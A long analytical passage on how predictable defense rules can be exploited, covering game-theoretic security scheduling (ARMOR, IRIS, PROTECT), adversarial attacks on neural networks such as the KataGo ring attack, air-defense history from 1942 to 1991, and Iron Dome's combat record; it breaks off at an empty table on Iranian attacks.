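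Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint if they have information that the software lacks. If they forbid one on road C, the software must choose A and B every time, and an attacker who notices can use C. ARMOR warns about overrides that badly distort the probabilities but does not block them. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely used this option, though including it helped persuade them to trust the system. Officers also disliked an early version that planned dog patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser schedule. This flexibility was probably necessary for them to accept the system, but it returns part of the choice to people, who tend to fall into patterns when they try to act randomly.

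A record of one shift over two weeks shows how little an observer can learn in a short time. In the first week, the police never used checkpoint 4 and made 5 percent of their placements at checkpoint 2. In the second week, checkpoint 4 accounted for 14 percent and checkpoint 2 for 24 percent. An observer who left after the first week might have concluded that road 4 was always clear. The percentages are consistent with 21 placements a week, and with so few, differences this large can easily arise by chance even if the underlying probabilities stay the same.

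### What a quiet airport can prove

Jain and colleagues tested ARMOR's method in simulations based on the airport's own payoffs. Three dog teams scheduled this way earned the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams spread over the terminals with equal probability earned −1.47. The comparison shows that treating all terminals alike is wasteful. But the simulated attacker valued the terminals exactly as the software assumed and always made a best response. With the same number of dogs, a policy optimized for those assumptions could not have done worse than any other, so the test could not show whether the assumptions were right.

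In another simulation, the attacker had to find patterns for itself. The police placed one checkpoint on one of five roads each day, and the attacker watched for up to 100 days, looking for repeated sequences. ARMOR's schedule did better than a regular cycle or a random schedule that never used the same road two days in a row. An attacker can exploit the ban on repeats by waiting until the checkpoint is on the most valuable road, which happens on one day in five on average, and using that road safely the next day. People making up a "random" schedule often avoid repeats without noticing.

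Results from the airport are harder to interpret. In the 15 months before ARMOR, police at the checkpoints detected four drug-related offenses, compared with 30 in 2008. In January 2009 alone, the police found firearms seven times, including one haul of 22 guns. Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints was not constant, so the police may have found more simply because they searched more cars. The people they caught also had little in common with the attacker in the model. Catching a driver who forgot a shotgun in the trunk does not show whether someone who had studied the checkpoints for weeks could avoid them.

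Jain and colleagues decided against a controlled trial that would switch between the old and new schedules about every six months. For a fair comparison, the economy, world politics and the number of attackers would all have to stay the same, and an attacker who watched through a switch would see a mixture of both policies. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues add that it would be ethically difficult to give travelers less than the best available protection for an experiment, and that security agencies are reluctant to share their evaluations. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, warn that computer scientists' usual tests, such as speed and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to whether such a system reduces risk.

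Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence may be that security forces adopted the software and kept using it. This is evidence that officers found it useful, but they liked it partly because it spared them the work of making schedules. A system could do that and still be easy for an attacker to predict.

A long period without attacks would add little evidence that better patrols work. An airport that averaged one serious attack per decade under its old schedule would still have a 37 percent chance of a decade without any. If better patrols halved the rate, the chance would be 61 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the patrols halve the rate or do nothing should be only 62 percent confident that they work after ten years without an attack. Nobody outside the attackers' circle knows whether there were any plots, or how many the patrols deterred.

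On November 1, 2013, a gunman killed a security officer in Terminal 3 of the Los Angeles airport. Neither this attack nor a year without one shows whether ARMOR works, because a few checkpoints and dog teams will miss some attackers even under the best possible schedule.

### Eight doors and three guards

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, paid volunteers to play attackers because they could not experiment on real ones. Their game represented the airport's eight terminals as eight doors with treasure behind them, guarded by three pirates. The player chose one door, won points if it was unguarded and lost points if a pirate was there. Each door had its own rewards and penalties for both sides, and the player could see them.

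The study involved 218 people, mainly engineering students, and 2,960 games. Players in the main experiment started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and left with an average of $13.09. Before choosing a door, some saw nothing of the guards' behavior, some saw where the guards stood in five or 20 rounds, and others were told the exact probability of a guard at each door. The researchers used four sets of payoffs, one of them zero-sum. They chose the other three so that a small departure from the predicted choice could greatly reduce the defender's payoff.

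They compared ARMOR's algorithm with simple alternatives and with a new method called COBRA. The table gives the defender's results for the first set of payoffs, with players who knew the exact probabilities. The cautious policy maximizes the defender's worst possible result.

| Policy | Average payoff predicted | Average payoff at the worst door | Average payoff against the players |
|---|---|---|---|
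| ARMOR's algorithm | 0.39 | −5.00 | −2.19 |
| COBRA | −0.30 | −5.00 | −0.33 |
| Cautious policy | −1.63 | −1.63 | between −1.63 and −1.00 |

ARMOR's algorithm made the most optimistic prediction of the three but got the worst result. Only 12.5 percent of the players chose the door it predicted, the same share as if they had picked at random among eight doors.

Players could depart from the prediction and still be making a best response, because the algorithm makes several doors equally attractive to the attacker and assumes that the attacker will choose whichever of them is best for the defender. In the three sets of payoffs that were not zero-sum, choosing differently among tied doors would alone have reduced the defender's average payoff to between −1.3 and −2.0, so ties may explain much of the gap between prediction and result.

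A defender may announce 51 percent protection for site A to steer an attacker toward site B. But an attacker who can't tell a 49 percent chance of a hit from a 51 percent chance may choose between the sites at random. That raises the defender's average loss from 0.51 to 0.99, which is more than it would be under the minimax policy.

COBRA allows for human behavior in two ways. It assumes that a player may choose any door within 2.5 points of the best one, and bases the defender's strategy on whichever of these choices is worst for the defender. It also assumes that people with little information start by believing the guards are spread evenly. With three guards and eight doors, this would mean a 37.5 percent chance of a guard at each door. If the actual chance at one door is 80 percent, a player who gives equal weight to the initial belief and the truth will act as if it were about 59 percent.

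When players had seen nothing, allowing for this belief helped the defender greatly. With the second set of payoffs, giving it full weight instead of none raised the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.7. The defender could concentrate its guards at the doors uninformed people were likely to choose, but policies that concentrated them heavily did badly against players who knew the probabilities.

The zero-sum games are the closest to a missile attack. In these games, ARMOR's algorithm and the cautious policy are identical, and any mistake by the player helps the defender. A policy that also exploited players' belief that guards were evenly spread did significantly better than the cautious policy against players who had watched five rounds, but worse against those who had watched 20 or knew the probabilities. A defender can therefore benefit from an attacker's ignorance for a while, but in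 a war may not know how many observations the enemy has made.

COBRA's advantage is less secure than it looks in the table, because its results depend on settings the researchers had to choose. With the third set of payoffs and full information, ARMOR's algorithm did significantly better than every alternative. The researchers then tried a different COBRA setting on 40 new players, and it scored −1.35, compared with −1.50 for ARMOR's algorithm. They were surprised to find that allowing for the mistaken belief often improved results even when players had been given the true probabilities. They suggest this is because people struggle to weigh up complicated policies, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

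The students also had far less reason to think hard than a military staff would. They chose one door, for a few cents a point, and moved on to another game. A military staff can spend weeks planning a salvo, run simulations and correct its mistakes in the next attack. The experiment is good evidence that a defender should not rely on an opponent to break ties in the defender's favor, but much weaker evidence that a determined enemy will fail to find a best response.

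### Air marshals and harbor patrols

The team's next system, IRIS, schedules armed air marshals on American flights. The Federal Air Marshal Service began a trial of IRIS in October 2009 after an internal review whose details it kept secret. This scheduling problem is far larger than the airport's. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues cite public estimates of thousands of marshals and tens of thousands of flights a day.

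A marshal also has to follow a feasible route, which limits the probabilities the service can choose. In one example, a single marshal can take flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. The service cannot cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered, because the marshal is on flight 2 either way. Air defenses have similar constraints, since moving a launcher usually changes the protection of several places at once. In a simulation with 2,571 flights and invented payoffs, choosing schedules with equal probability achieved 81 percent of IRIS's payoff.

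PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols in harbors, drops the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. It uses a model called *quantal response*, in which the attacker is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes chooses a worse one. The probability of attacking target i is

e^(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the payoff the attacker expects from that target and λ measures how reliably it picks the best one. If two targets offer payoffs of 2 and 1, the attacker chooses the better one half the time when λ is 0, 73 percent of the time when λ is 1, and 99 percent of the time when λ is 5.

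*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) reports that in experiments this model coped better with real-world uncertainties than one with a perfectly rational attacker. The Coast Guard also had a team play attackers and compare patrols from before and after PROTECT was introduced. This is a better test than counting arrests, because the team was looking for weaknesses. But mock attackers share much of the defender's training and may overlook what an outsider would try.

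PROTECT started in Boston in 2011, and the Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) describes tests in New York. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reports that PROTECT was also working in Los Angeles and Houston by June 2016. Milind Tambe, who led the research, told the outlet that all the team's systems were still in use and that a company run by his former students had taken over ARMOR.

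### Attackers that learn by playing

A program can try far more attacks than a student choosing doors. To train one, researchers freeze the defender's policy and have the program play against it millions of times, with a reward for each win. The program varies its moves and repeats what works, so it needs no theory about its opponent. The damage it does after training is a lower bound on what a best response would do, since longer or better training might find a more damaging attack.

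In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to attack neural networks that controlled simulated humanoid robots. The victim networks had become skilled by playing against other versions of themselves. An attacking program could play against a victim without limit but could not look inside its network. In one contest, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the attacker controlled the blocker. It learned to win reliably with less than 3 percent as much practice as the victim had. It won by dropping to the ground and moving its limbs in odd ways, which made the runner fall over, rather than by blocking well. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner did much better against this attack but worse against normal opponents.

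Tony Wang and colleagues attacked a much stronger target, KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Their attacking program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it did not use the network's internal calculations to find attacks. In its best-known attack, it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save them.

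The attack also won some games against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. It is simple enough for people to learn, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a Go program without computer help during play. A defender therefore can't assume that an enemy needs equal computing power to use such a weakness, which may take a great deal of computing to find but very little to use afterward.

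In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of repairing the weakness. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developers, was to add positions from the known attack to its training. The second was to train attacker and defender alternately against each other over repeated rounds. The third was to build a new defender on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91 percent of games against the first, 81 percent against the second and 78 percent against the third, mostly with variations on the same ring. Testing the defenses only against the original attack would have missed these failures.

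Nobody wrote KataGo's policy as a list of rules, and its developers could not have explained in advance why it would misjudge a ring of stones. This did not protect it, because an attacker can find a move that works without knowing why. However, KataGo is free to download, so its defeat does not show what would happen to a program that attackers could not obtain. Gleave's attackers had no access to the networks' internals, but they still had unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed. An enemy facing a real battery uses up resources with every attempt, and the defender may change the settings before the next one. An enemy with a captured or purchased copy can practice with fewer resources.

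A written rule is often easier to check for such weaknesses than a large neural network. A defender can work out by hand that "first come, first served" lets decoys use up every shot before the armed objects arrive. The owner of a network usually has to search for weaknesses by training attackers against it, as the enemy would, and can't be sure that an unsuccessful search was long enough.

Any comparison between learned and fixed rules for assigning interceptors therefore needs a new attacker trained against each rule. Suppose, hypothetically, that a learned rule lets through three of 30 armed drones in the attacks it trained on, while a fixed rule lets through five. If newly trained attackers get nine drones past the learned rule and six past the fixed one, the fixed rule is the safer choice against an enemy who can practice. Both results would still depend on the simulator. An attacker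 may succeed by exploiting an error in the simulated radar that real radars do not have, or fail to find a tactic because the simulator does not allow it.

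## Case histories from 1942 to 1991

Case histories come from real wars, so they don't depend on the accuracy of a simulator, but nobody can fight a war again with one thing changed. In most of the famous cases the attacker also had surprise, jamming or better aircraft, which makes it hard to say how much knowing the defender's rules contributed. Historians also write mostly about attacks that worked, so the famous cases exaggerate the value of this knowledge. Suppose it raises an attacker's chance of a striking success from 10 to 20 percent. Of 100 such attacks, 20 succeed and get into the books, and somebody who reads only about those 20 will think that knowing the rules almost guarantees success.

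The German night-fighter defense of the Second World War is the most useful case because the same two sides met hundreds of times and British scientists studied the losses.

### One interception at a time

In July 1940 the German air force put Colonel Josef Kammhuber in charge of stopping British bombers at night. He built a belt of control sectors, or boxes, that eventually ran from Denmark to the Paris area. The British called it the Kammhuber Line. Its operators were people, but they followed a procedure almost as rigid as software.

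By 1942 a long-range radar warned each box that bombers were coming, and most boxes had two precise tracking radars, one to follow a night fighter circling a radio beacon and one to follow the bomber it had the best chance of intercepting. Plotters projected both aircraft as colored dots on a screen, and a controller radioed courses and heights to the pilot until the fighter was about a mile behind the bomber and slightly below it. The crew then found the bomber with their own radar, if they had one, or by eye. A fighter that reached the edge of its box before it could attack had to return to its beacon and let the bomber go.

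This worked well against bombers whose crews chose their own routes and crossed the line one at a time over several hours. Accounts differ on how many interceptions a box could handle. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the official history of the Royal Canadian Air Force, says that a controller managed one at a time, though a box with two fighters might have had a second attack under way. Other histories give a maximum of about six an hour.

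The British had identified the German long-range radar by October 1941 and the tracking radar soon after. In February 1942, commandos carried off most of a tracking radar from Bruneval on the French coast. Intelligence officers fully understood that these radars guided fighters as well as guns only after they found some near night-fighter bases in Belgium and Denmark. They then tested their theory by photographing sites from the air and listening to how the Germans reacted to probes. By May 1942 they knew that controllers handled one interception at a time. They also knew that fighters rarely flew beyond the range of their ground radars, which let them work out the size and boundaries of the boxes.

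### A thousand bombers through eight boxes

Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that attacked Germany, had already asked its scientists whether its aircraft should fly closer together. The scientists compared losses on similar raids, with similar targets and weather, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). They recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour should reach the target on dark nights, and at least 80 when the moon was high, which headquarters ordered "with some trepidation".

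One worry was that the bombers would hit each other. The scientists reasoned that collisions would rise with the square of the number of bombers an hour. Since earlier raids had no recorded collisions, they estimated that even 1,000 aircraft an hour would have no more than one collision an hour. They also estimated that falling bombs would hit about five aircraft. Bomber Command later found that it had lost one aircraft to a collision in the raid that followed.

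In that raid, on the night of May 30, 1942, 1,047 aircraft set out for Cologne. They flew in a stream no more than 20 miles wide, with orders to finish within 90 minutes. The stream crossed only eight boxes, which could have attempted at most 72 interceptions in that time, even at six an hour each. The Germans made 25 guided interceptions, while hundreds of pilots and radar operators in other boxes had nothing to do. Such a stream saturates a defense in the same way as the simultaneous drones in the timing model.

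The effect on losses is harder to see. The figures come from the official history, with the percentages calculated from its totals.

| Target and date (1942) | Aircraft sent | Aircraft missing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lübeck, March 28 | 234 | 12 | 5.1% |
| Dortmund, April 14 and 15 | 360 | 13 | 3.6% |
| Cologne, May 30 | 1,047 | 41 | 3.9% |
| Cologne, Essen and Bremen, May 30 to June 25 | 3,070 | 125 | 4.1% |

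These numbers alone don't show that the bomber stream reduced losses. The loss rate at Cologne was slightly higher than on earlier attacks on the city, but a bright moon and a clear sky helped the fighters that night, and the rate was below the average for such conditions. To reach a thousand aircraft, Bomber Command had also sent crews from its training units, whose loss rate over the three big raids was 5.1 percent, well above that of the regular groups.

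The last and densest wave at Cologne lost only 1.9 percent of its bombers. The Government of Canada's history counts this in favor of the stream, but anti-aircraft guns caused most of the losses that night, and their fire had slackened by the time the last wave arrived. The low loss rate may therefore have more to do with the guns than with the boxes. The scientists' later comparisons are better evidence than any one raid. According to the Air Ministry, they "proved conclusively" that losses fell as bombers flew closer together in space and time, particularly on dark nights.

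The idle crews suggest that the German rules wasted part of the defense, since fighters tied to their beacons could not join a battle 50 miles away. But attackers could probably exploit the rules less than the number of idle crews implies, because a fighter outside its box would usually have had to search for bombers by eye. Apart from six successes during trials in 1941, no German crew shot down a bomber with the help of airborne radar until June 1942.

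In early May, before the Cologne raid, Kammhuber had asked for 600 more tracking radars, 270 more night fighters and 150,000 more ground staff so that he could extend the boxes to cover all of Germany. Hitler's government was preoccupied with the Soviet Union and refused. The line still grew, mostly in the west, and its results improved again as the Germans added boxes behind the first ones.

### Foil over Hamburg

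The British next attacked the radars with Window, the code name for strips of aluminum foil. Bombers dropped the strips in bundles, and each bundle produced an echo like an aircraft's. *Operation Gomorrah*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the British had held Window back for more than a year. They feared that the Germans would copy it and use it over British cities.

British bombers first dropped chaff on the night of July 24, 1943, on the way to Hamburg. German controllers could not pick out real bombers among the false echoes, and the radars that aimed the guns and searchlights failed too. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent. On three more raids against Hamburg over the next ten days, the loss rate rose to 2.2, 3.6, and 4.1 percent. A violent thunderstorm contributed to the last figure, but the rise from the first raid to the third suggests that most of the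 advantage from surprise lasted less than a week.

To use Window, the British had to know the wavelength of the German radars, which they could measure from captured equipment, but not the German engagement policy. An attacker likewise does not need to know the policy when a battery can't tell warheads from decoys. The Germans' mistake was to make fighters, guns and searchlights all depend on radars that the same foil strips could blind.

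### Letting the fighters loose

Major Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had already proposed intercepting bombers without radar. He got permission to try his idea earlier in 1943, during the battle over the Ruhr, which the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* describes as a test of whether the boxes could protect German industry. In his method, *Wilde Sau* (wild boar), single-engined day fighters flew to the city under attack and looked for bombers against the light of searchlights, flares and fires. After Hamburg, the German air force quickly expanded his unit. It also introduced *Zahme Sau* (tame boar), in which night fighters left their boxes, gathered at radio beacons, and followed a running radio commentary into the bomber stream. There they hunted on their own until they ran short of fuel or ammunition.

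Some crews disliked the change. The radar operator of an experienced box crew, quoted in the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, recalled his first such night, over Berlin in August 1943. His crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time, shot down two without using radar, and landed at an unfamiliar airfield without enough fuel to get home. They agreed the night had been a success, but they thought of themselves as lone operators and did not like the crowd.

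Over Berlin on August 31 the British lost 47 of 622 aircraft, or 7.6 percent. Three nights later they sent only their best types and still lost 6.3 percent, after which their commander, Arthur Harris, put off further attacks on the city until the winter. Both rates are far above the 3.9 percent at Cologne, but Berlin is much deeper in Germany, so its attackers spent far longer within reach of fighters and guns. The Air Ministry offers a fairer comparison, saying that against similar numbers of bombers, the free-roaming fighters of early 1944 shot down about as many as the controlled fighters had before Window. By giving up tight control, the Germans regained their earlier effectiveness but did not improve much on it.

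The new tactics were less predictable in that the British could no longer map the boxes and count how many fighters they would meet. But fighters that roam freely need other rules to keep them out of each other's way, and an enemy can learn those too. Anti-aircraft gunners had to keep their fire below an agreed height to avoid hitting their own pilots. The fighters also had to go where the Germans thought the target was, which the British could influence. On August 17, 1943, a few fast bombers dropped marker flares over Berlin, and most of the German fighters went there while the main force bombed the rocket research station at Peenemünde, more than 100 miles to the north. Some pilots realized the mistake in time to catch the last wave, which suffered most of the night's 40 losses. Later the British also broadcast false instructions in fluent German on the fighters' radio channels.

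*A game-theoretic analysis of electronic warfare tactics* (Blum, 2004) models two such Allied bluffs as zero-sum games, one about where an attack will come and the other about when. In these games, a defender facing bluffs should usually wait longer before sending interceptors than it otherwise would, and in the situations where it should send them, it has to do so at random. The attacker gains from bluffing unless a bluff takes too many resources, and bluffing about the place generally works better than bluffing about the time.

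Blum's result extends the two-site example to a defender who receives a signal that may be false. If controllers always send the fighters to the first flares, the enemy will drop flares over the wrong city every time, but if they always ignore the first flares, the enemy can stop bluffing and the fighters will arrive late. Controllers therefore need to choose between the two responses at random, though a controller in 1943 could hardly have calculated the right probabilities.

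The British also shortened their raids to give the fighters less time over the target. They raised the planned arrival rate from ten bombers a minute to 30, because their scientists had found that raids of more than 35 minutes lost more aircraft. The Germans gave up Wilde Sau in spring 1944. Pilots with few instruments had crashed in bad weather, and the aircraft had worn out because other units flew them by day. By then the Germans had a new airborne radar that worked through the foil, so the Zahme Sau crews could keep attacking inside the bomber stream.

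### When the attacker is the predictable one

German listeners had for some time been able to predict British raids because crews tested their radios and radar before each one. By mid-afternoon the listeners could often tell that an attack was coming, which squadrons would take part and what routes they would use. In 1942 the usefulness of these warnings depended on luck, because the listening service and Kammhuber had no direct chain of command between them and their informal arrangements sometimes broke down.

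By the winter of 1943–44 the British were also predictable in the air. They usually sent one long stream of bombers to one target and dropped markers along the way, which helped German fighters find the stream. The Air Ministry says that Bomber Command's scientists had long worried about these "stereotyped" attacks and had proposed smaller forces, widely separated routes, no markers on the way and more diversions. Headquarters saw the merit of this but wanted to be sure that the old tactics had stopped working, and Harris ordered the change only after several nights of heavy losses. On March 30, 1944, in a raid on Nuremberg that still followed the old pattern, the British lost 95 of 795 bombers, almost 12 percent. Apart from that raid and one on Berlin the same month, losses declined steadily under the new tactics.

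After every raid, the scientists mapped the routes, the diversions and the place of each known loss. Intercepted German radio traffic also showed where the fighters had gathered and when they moved, but the scientists did not add those movements to their maps until early 1944. The Air Ministry thinks this omission probably delayed their discovery of the cause. Auditors of an engagement policy can make the same mistake if they check each decision against the rules but never plot what the enemy was doing at the time.

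In June 1944 the scientists recommended sending 300 bombers to the Ruhr in six groups of 50, on routes spread over about 300 miles. Two years earlier, this plan would have given the boxes the scattered targets they were built to handle, but the defender had since changed its policy, which reversed the best response.

### Argentina and the destroyers it also owned

When Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, British Type 42 destroyers protected the fleet with a long-range missile called Sea Dart. Argentina had bought two ships of the same class, with the same missile, a few years before. Its pilots could therefore practice against their own navy and see how late the radar detected an aircraft flying just above the waves, and how poorly the missile performed against one.

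Argentine aircraft, flying very low, sank or fatally damaged four British warships, two of them Type 42 destroyers, as well as a landing ship and a large container ship. They used bombs and a few French anti-ship missiles.

Flying low also caused some bombs to fail. About a dozen hit British ships without exploding, in many cases because the pilot had released them too close to the sea for the fuse to arm. Some of those ships would otherwise have sunk. The attack most likely to get past a defense is not always the one that does the most damage, and the Argentine pilots had practiced only getting past the defense when they trained against their own destroyers.

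Owning the ships may have added little. Every air force knew that radar has trouble near the surface of the sea, and Argentina's pilots would probably have flown low anyway. The trials gave them details and confidence, but they could not learn from them where the British ships were or what orders the crews had. The weakness was also in the equipment, and no rule about when to fire would have helped a radar detect an aircraft below its horizon.

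The British could not redesign Sea Dart during the war, so they changed how they used their ships. They paired a destroyer with a frigate that carried a short-range missile better suited to low targets, and fighters from the aircraft carriers shot down about twenty attackers. The pairing was an improvement, but it depended on neither ship blocking the other's fire. On May 25 the destroyer HMS Coventry turned across the line of fire of the frigate protecting it, and Argentine bombs sank the destroyer within minutes. After the war the navy fitted more of its ships with automatic guns for close defense.

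### The Bekaa Valley, before and after

Syria moved mobile missile batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1981 and had 19 there by June 1982. On June 9, during its invasion of Lebanon, Israel sent drones toward them that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired. Israel then located the radars by their signals and struck the batteries with missiles, artillery and aircraft. By most accounts it destroyed 17 of the 19 that day and lost no aircraft to them.

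Israel exploited the missile batteries' simple rule of turning on the radar and firing when a raid appeared. It had learned where the batteries were and what their radar signals looked like by flying reconnaissance drones over the valley for about a year. It had also fought against the same type of missile in the 1973 war.

On October 7, 1973, Israel tried to destroy the Syrian missile batteries near the Golan Heights and failed, losing six aircraft and destroying only one battery. It knew roughly how the batteries behaved, but its pictures were out of date and many of the mobile batteries had moved. Before Israel's successful attack in 1982, the Syrians had left their batteries in much the same places for months, where drones could film them. The difference in outcome therefore had at least as much to do with whether the batteries had moved as with their firing rule. Syria could easily have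 fixed this weakness by moving them every few days.

By 1982 Israel also had better jamming, better missiles and live video from the drones, and it attacked when the Syrians did not expect it. Nobody has published a way to separate the effect of the decoys from the effects of these other factors. Israel also had strong reasons to keep the details secret and to let its enemies believe the method was unbeatable.

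Syria sent more missile batteries to the valley that summer and lost several of those too, but the collapse of 1982 was not permanent. In early 1983 the Soviet Union provided Soviet-crewed, longer-range missiles that could threaten aircraft over Lebanon from inside Syria. That December, Syrian gunners and missile crews shot down two American carrier aircraft on a raid over Lebanon.

### Decoys over Iraq

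Iraq's air defense in January 1991 was closer to a modern automated system. A French company had built a computer network that collected reports from radars and observers, passed them to regional control centers, and assigned targets to fighters and missile batteries. The network was designed for raids by a few dozen aircraft from Iran or Israel, but the coalition that wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait planned to send hundreds. France belonged to the coalition, and American analysts had spent months mapping which centers controlled which batteries.

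In the early hours of January 17, 1991, helicopters, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles struck Iraqi radars and control centers. Decoys followed, including target drones that a US Air Force team launched from the ground and gliders that Navy and Marine aircraft released in flight. When Iraqi batteries turned on their radars to engage the decoys, nearby American aircraft fired missiles that homed in on the radar signals. Iraq's crews followed much the same rule as Syria's had in the Bekaa nine years earlier, even though armies everywhere had studied that attack.

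Within days, most Iraqi crews left their radars off or used them only briefly, and many fired their missiles without guidance. This saved equipment and lives, but unguided missiles hardly ever hit. The coalition lost 38 airplanes in combat in six weeks, or fewer than one for every 2,500 flights. Most were lost to guns and heat-seeking missiles that needed no radar, and coalition pilots soon flew too high for most of these weapons to reach them.

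The Iraqis had no good engagement policy left. A crew that transmitted at every apparent raid would lose its radar to an aircraft waiting behind a decoy, but never transmitting would let the bombers pass overhead safely. Switching on rarely and at random might have kept the attackers more cautious for longer, but it would have required crews willing to accept the risk and perhaps a network to coordinate them. The first night's bombing had already broken up that network. Iraq would probably have lost control of its airspace under any engagement policy, because the coalition's stealth aircraft and cruise missiles did not depend on how the batteries reacted to decoys.

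## Combat record in Israel and the Gulf, 2011 to 2026

Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, entered service in March 2011. Each battery predicts where a rocket will land and uses that prediction to decide whether to intercept it, as Armstrong explained in The National Interest's *Iron Dome*. Israel has never hidden this rule, the system's main one, so Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the main armed groups in Gaza, could plan around it from the first day.

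The filter saved many interceptors. In eight days of fighting in November 2012, the Israeli army counted 1,354 rockets reaching Israel. It said that its five batteries intercepted 421, that 58 hit urban areas and that 875 fell in open ground. If the batteries had fired at every rocket, they would have needed almost three times as many interceptors.

### Iron Dome's results in Gaza

The table uses the army's figures, percentages calculated from them, and Israeli press reports.

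| Fighting | Share of rockets heading for populated areas | Claimed interception rate | Hits on populated areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 35% | 85–88% | 58 (police counted 109) |
| July–August 2014 | 24% | 83–92% | about 120 |
| May 2019 | 40% | 86% | 35 |
| May 2021 | 36% | 90–95% | disputed |
| August 2022 | 40% | 97% | about 12 |

Outsiders cannot verify most of these numbers. Armstrong estimated that if the batteries performed as claimed in 2012, they prevented 1,778 casualties and $80 million in property damage. INFORMS, the society that published his study, reports that the same method yields an estimate of 525 casualties prevented in 2014.

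Armstrong later checked the claims against insurance records. Interceptors protect buildings as well as people, while sirens and shelters protect mainly people. A fall in damage claims per rocket therefore suggests that interception is working, and any further fall in casualties suggests better civil defense. He compared the 2012 and 2014 conflicts with two that preceded Iron Dome, Lebanon in 2006 and Gaza in 2008–09, and adjusted for warhead size.

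In 2014 claims per rocket were 59 to 75 percent lower than in the earlier conflicts. Iron Dome therefore probably stopped about that share of all dangerous rockets, including those aimed at places no battery covered. Better shelters and warnings cut deaths by roughly another two-thirds. In 2012 claims per rocket were 32 percent lower than in Lebanon but 10 percent higher than in the earlier Gaza fighting, so the interceptors may have made little difference that year.

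In The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*, Armstrong writes that he still thinks the army overstated its 2012 success. He also noticed that two army briefings, two days apart in August 2022, gave different success rates for the same wars. One gave 75 percent for 2012 and 80 percent for 2014, and the other gave 86 and 89 percent. An army that wants its enemies to think rockets are useless has a reason to overstate its success rate. Because the baseline is so uncertain, a drop of a few points in the claimed rate is weak evidence that an attacker has found a better tactic.

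### Bigger salvos

In May 2019, militants fired more than 690 rockets and mortar shells from Gaza in two days and boasted that they had overwhelmed some batteries by concentrating their fire. Armstrong compared the boast with the army's numbers in The National Interest's *Rocket Killer*. On the evening of May 5, 117 rockets flew toward the city of Ashdod within an hour. If about 60 percent were heading for open ground, the battery had about 47 to stop. One got through and killed a man running for shelter. Stopping 47 rockets at once would have been almost impossible, so they probably arrived over much of the hour.

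Over the two days, the army claimed to have intercepted 86 percent of the projectiles it engaged, compared with about 90 percent in 2014. By those figures, the share that got through rose from about 10 percent to 14 percent, and Armstrong thinks the new firing tactics raised losses by about 40 percent. The militants had also begun to fire near the batteries instead of avoiding them.

In May 2021 the salvos were much larger. Armstrong reported in *Gaza's enhanced rocket technology challenges Israel's defences* (The Conversation) that militants had launched up to 137 rockets within five minutes and 470 in the first 24 hours. The single-day peaks had been 316 in 2012 and 192 in 2014. Shohat and Ramati, in *Improved Iron Dome stands up to tougher, newer challenges*, count about 4,360 rockets over 11 days, most of them fired in intensive salvos meant to overwhelm the batteries.

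Accounts differ on how well this worked. During the fighting, Armstrong calculated that at least 134 rockets had hit populated areas, assuming that 1,210 interceptions were 90 percent of the rockets engaged. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome* gives 1,428 interceptions, a rate of 95 percent and only 60 to 70 hits. The total number of hits cannot fall as a war goes on, so at least one of these accounts is wrong. In the first four days, one Israeli died for every 206 rockets that reached the country, compared with one for every 1,429 in 2014. Larger salvos may explain part of the difference, but the rockets were also bigger and more of them reached central Israel.

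The militants clearly changed how they fired, and they explained why in 2019. But large salvos exploit a battery's limited capacity, so they would have been just as useful against a battery with a secret filter or no filter. Firing near the batteries requires knowing their positions but not their engagement rules.

Militants would naturally respond to the filter by improving their aim, but the evidence that they did is weaker than it first appeared. In May 2021 Armstrong wrote that about half of the arriving rockets threatened populated areas, up from 22 percent in 2012 and 18 percent in 2014. His later figures are 36 percent for 2021 and 24 percent for 2014, and the army's count for 2012 works out to 35 percent. By these later figures, aim got worse and then recovered. Militants would also have wanted better aim even without the filter.

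Incendiary balloons are closer to a tactic designed around the defense, because Iron Dome does not engage them. On October 7, 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets within a few hours while its fighters broke through the border fence. The rockets kept soldiers and residents in their shelters, and no air defense could stop the ground attack that followed.

### Three attacks from Iran

Iran is more than 900 kilometers from Israel, so it needs far larger and more expensive weapons than the groups in Gaza do. Israel defends against them mainly with Arrow, a family of long-range interceptors. Arrow 3, the most capable in service, destroys missiles above the atmosphere. David's Sling covers the middle range, and Iron Dome covers the lowest tier. American forces add Patriot, ship-launched Standard missiles and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense).

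| Attack | Launched, by Israeli count | Interception claimed by Israel | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
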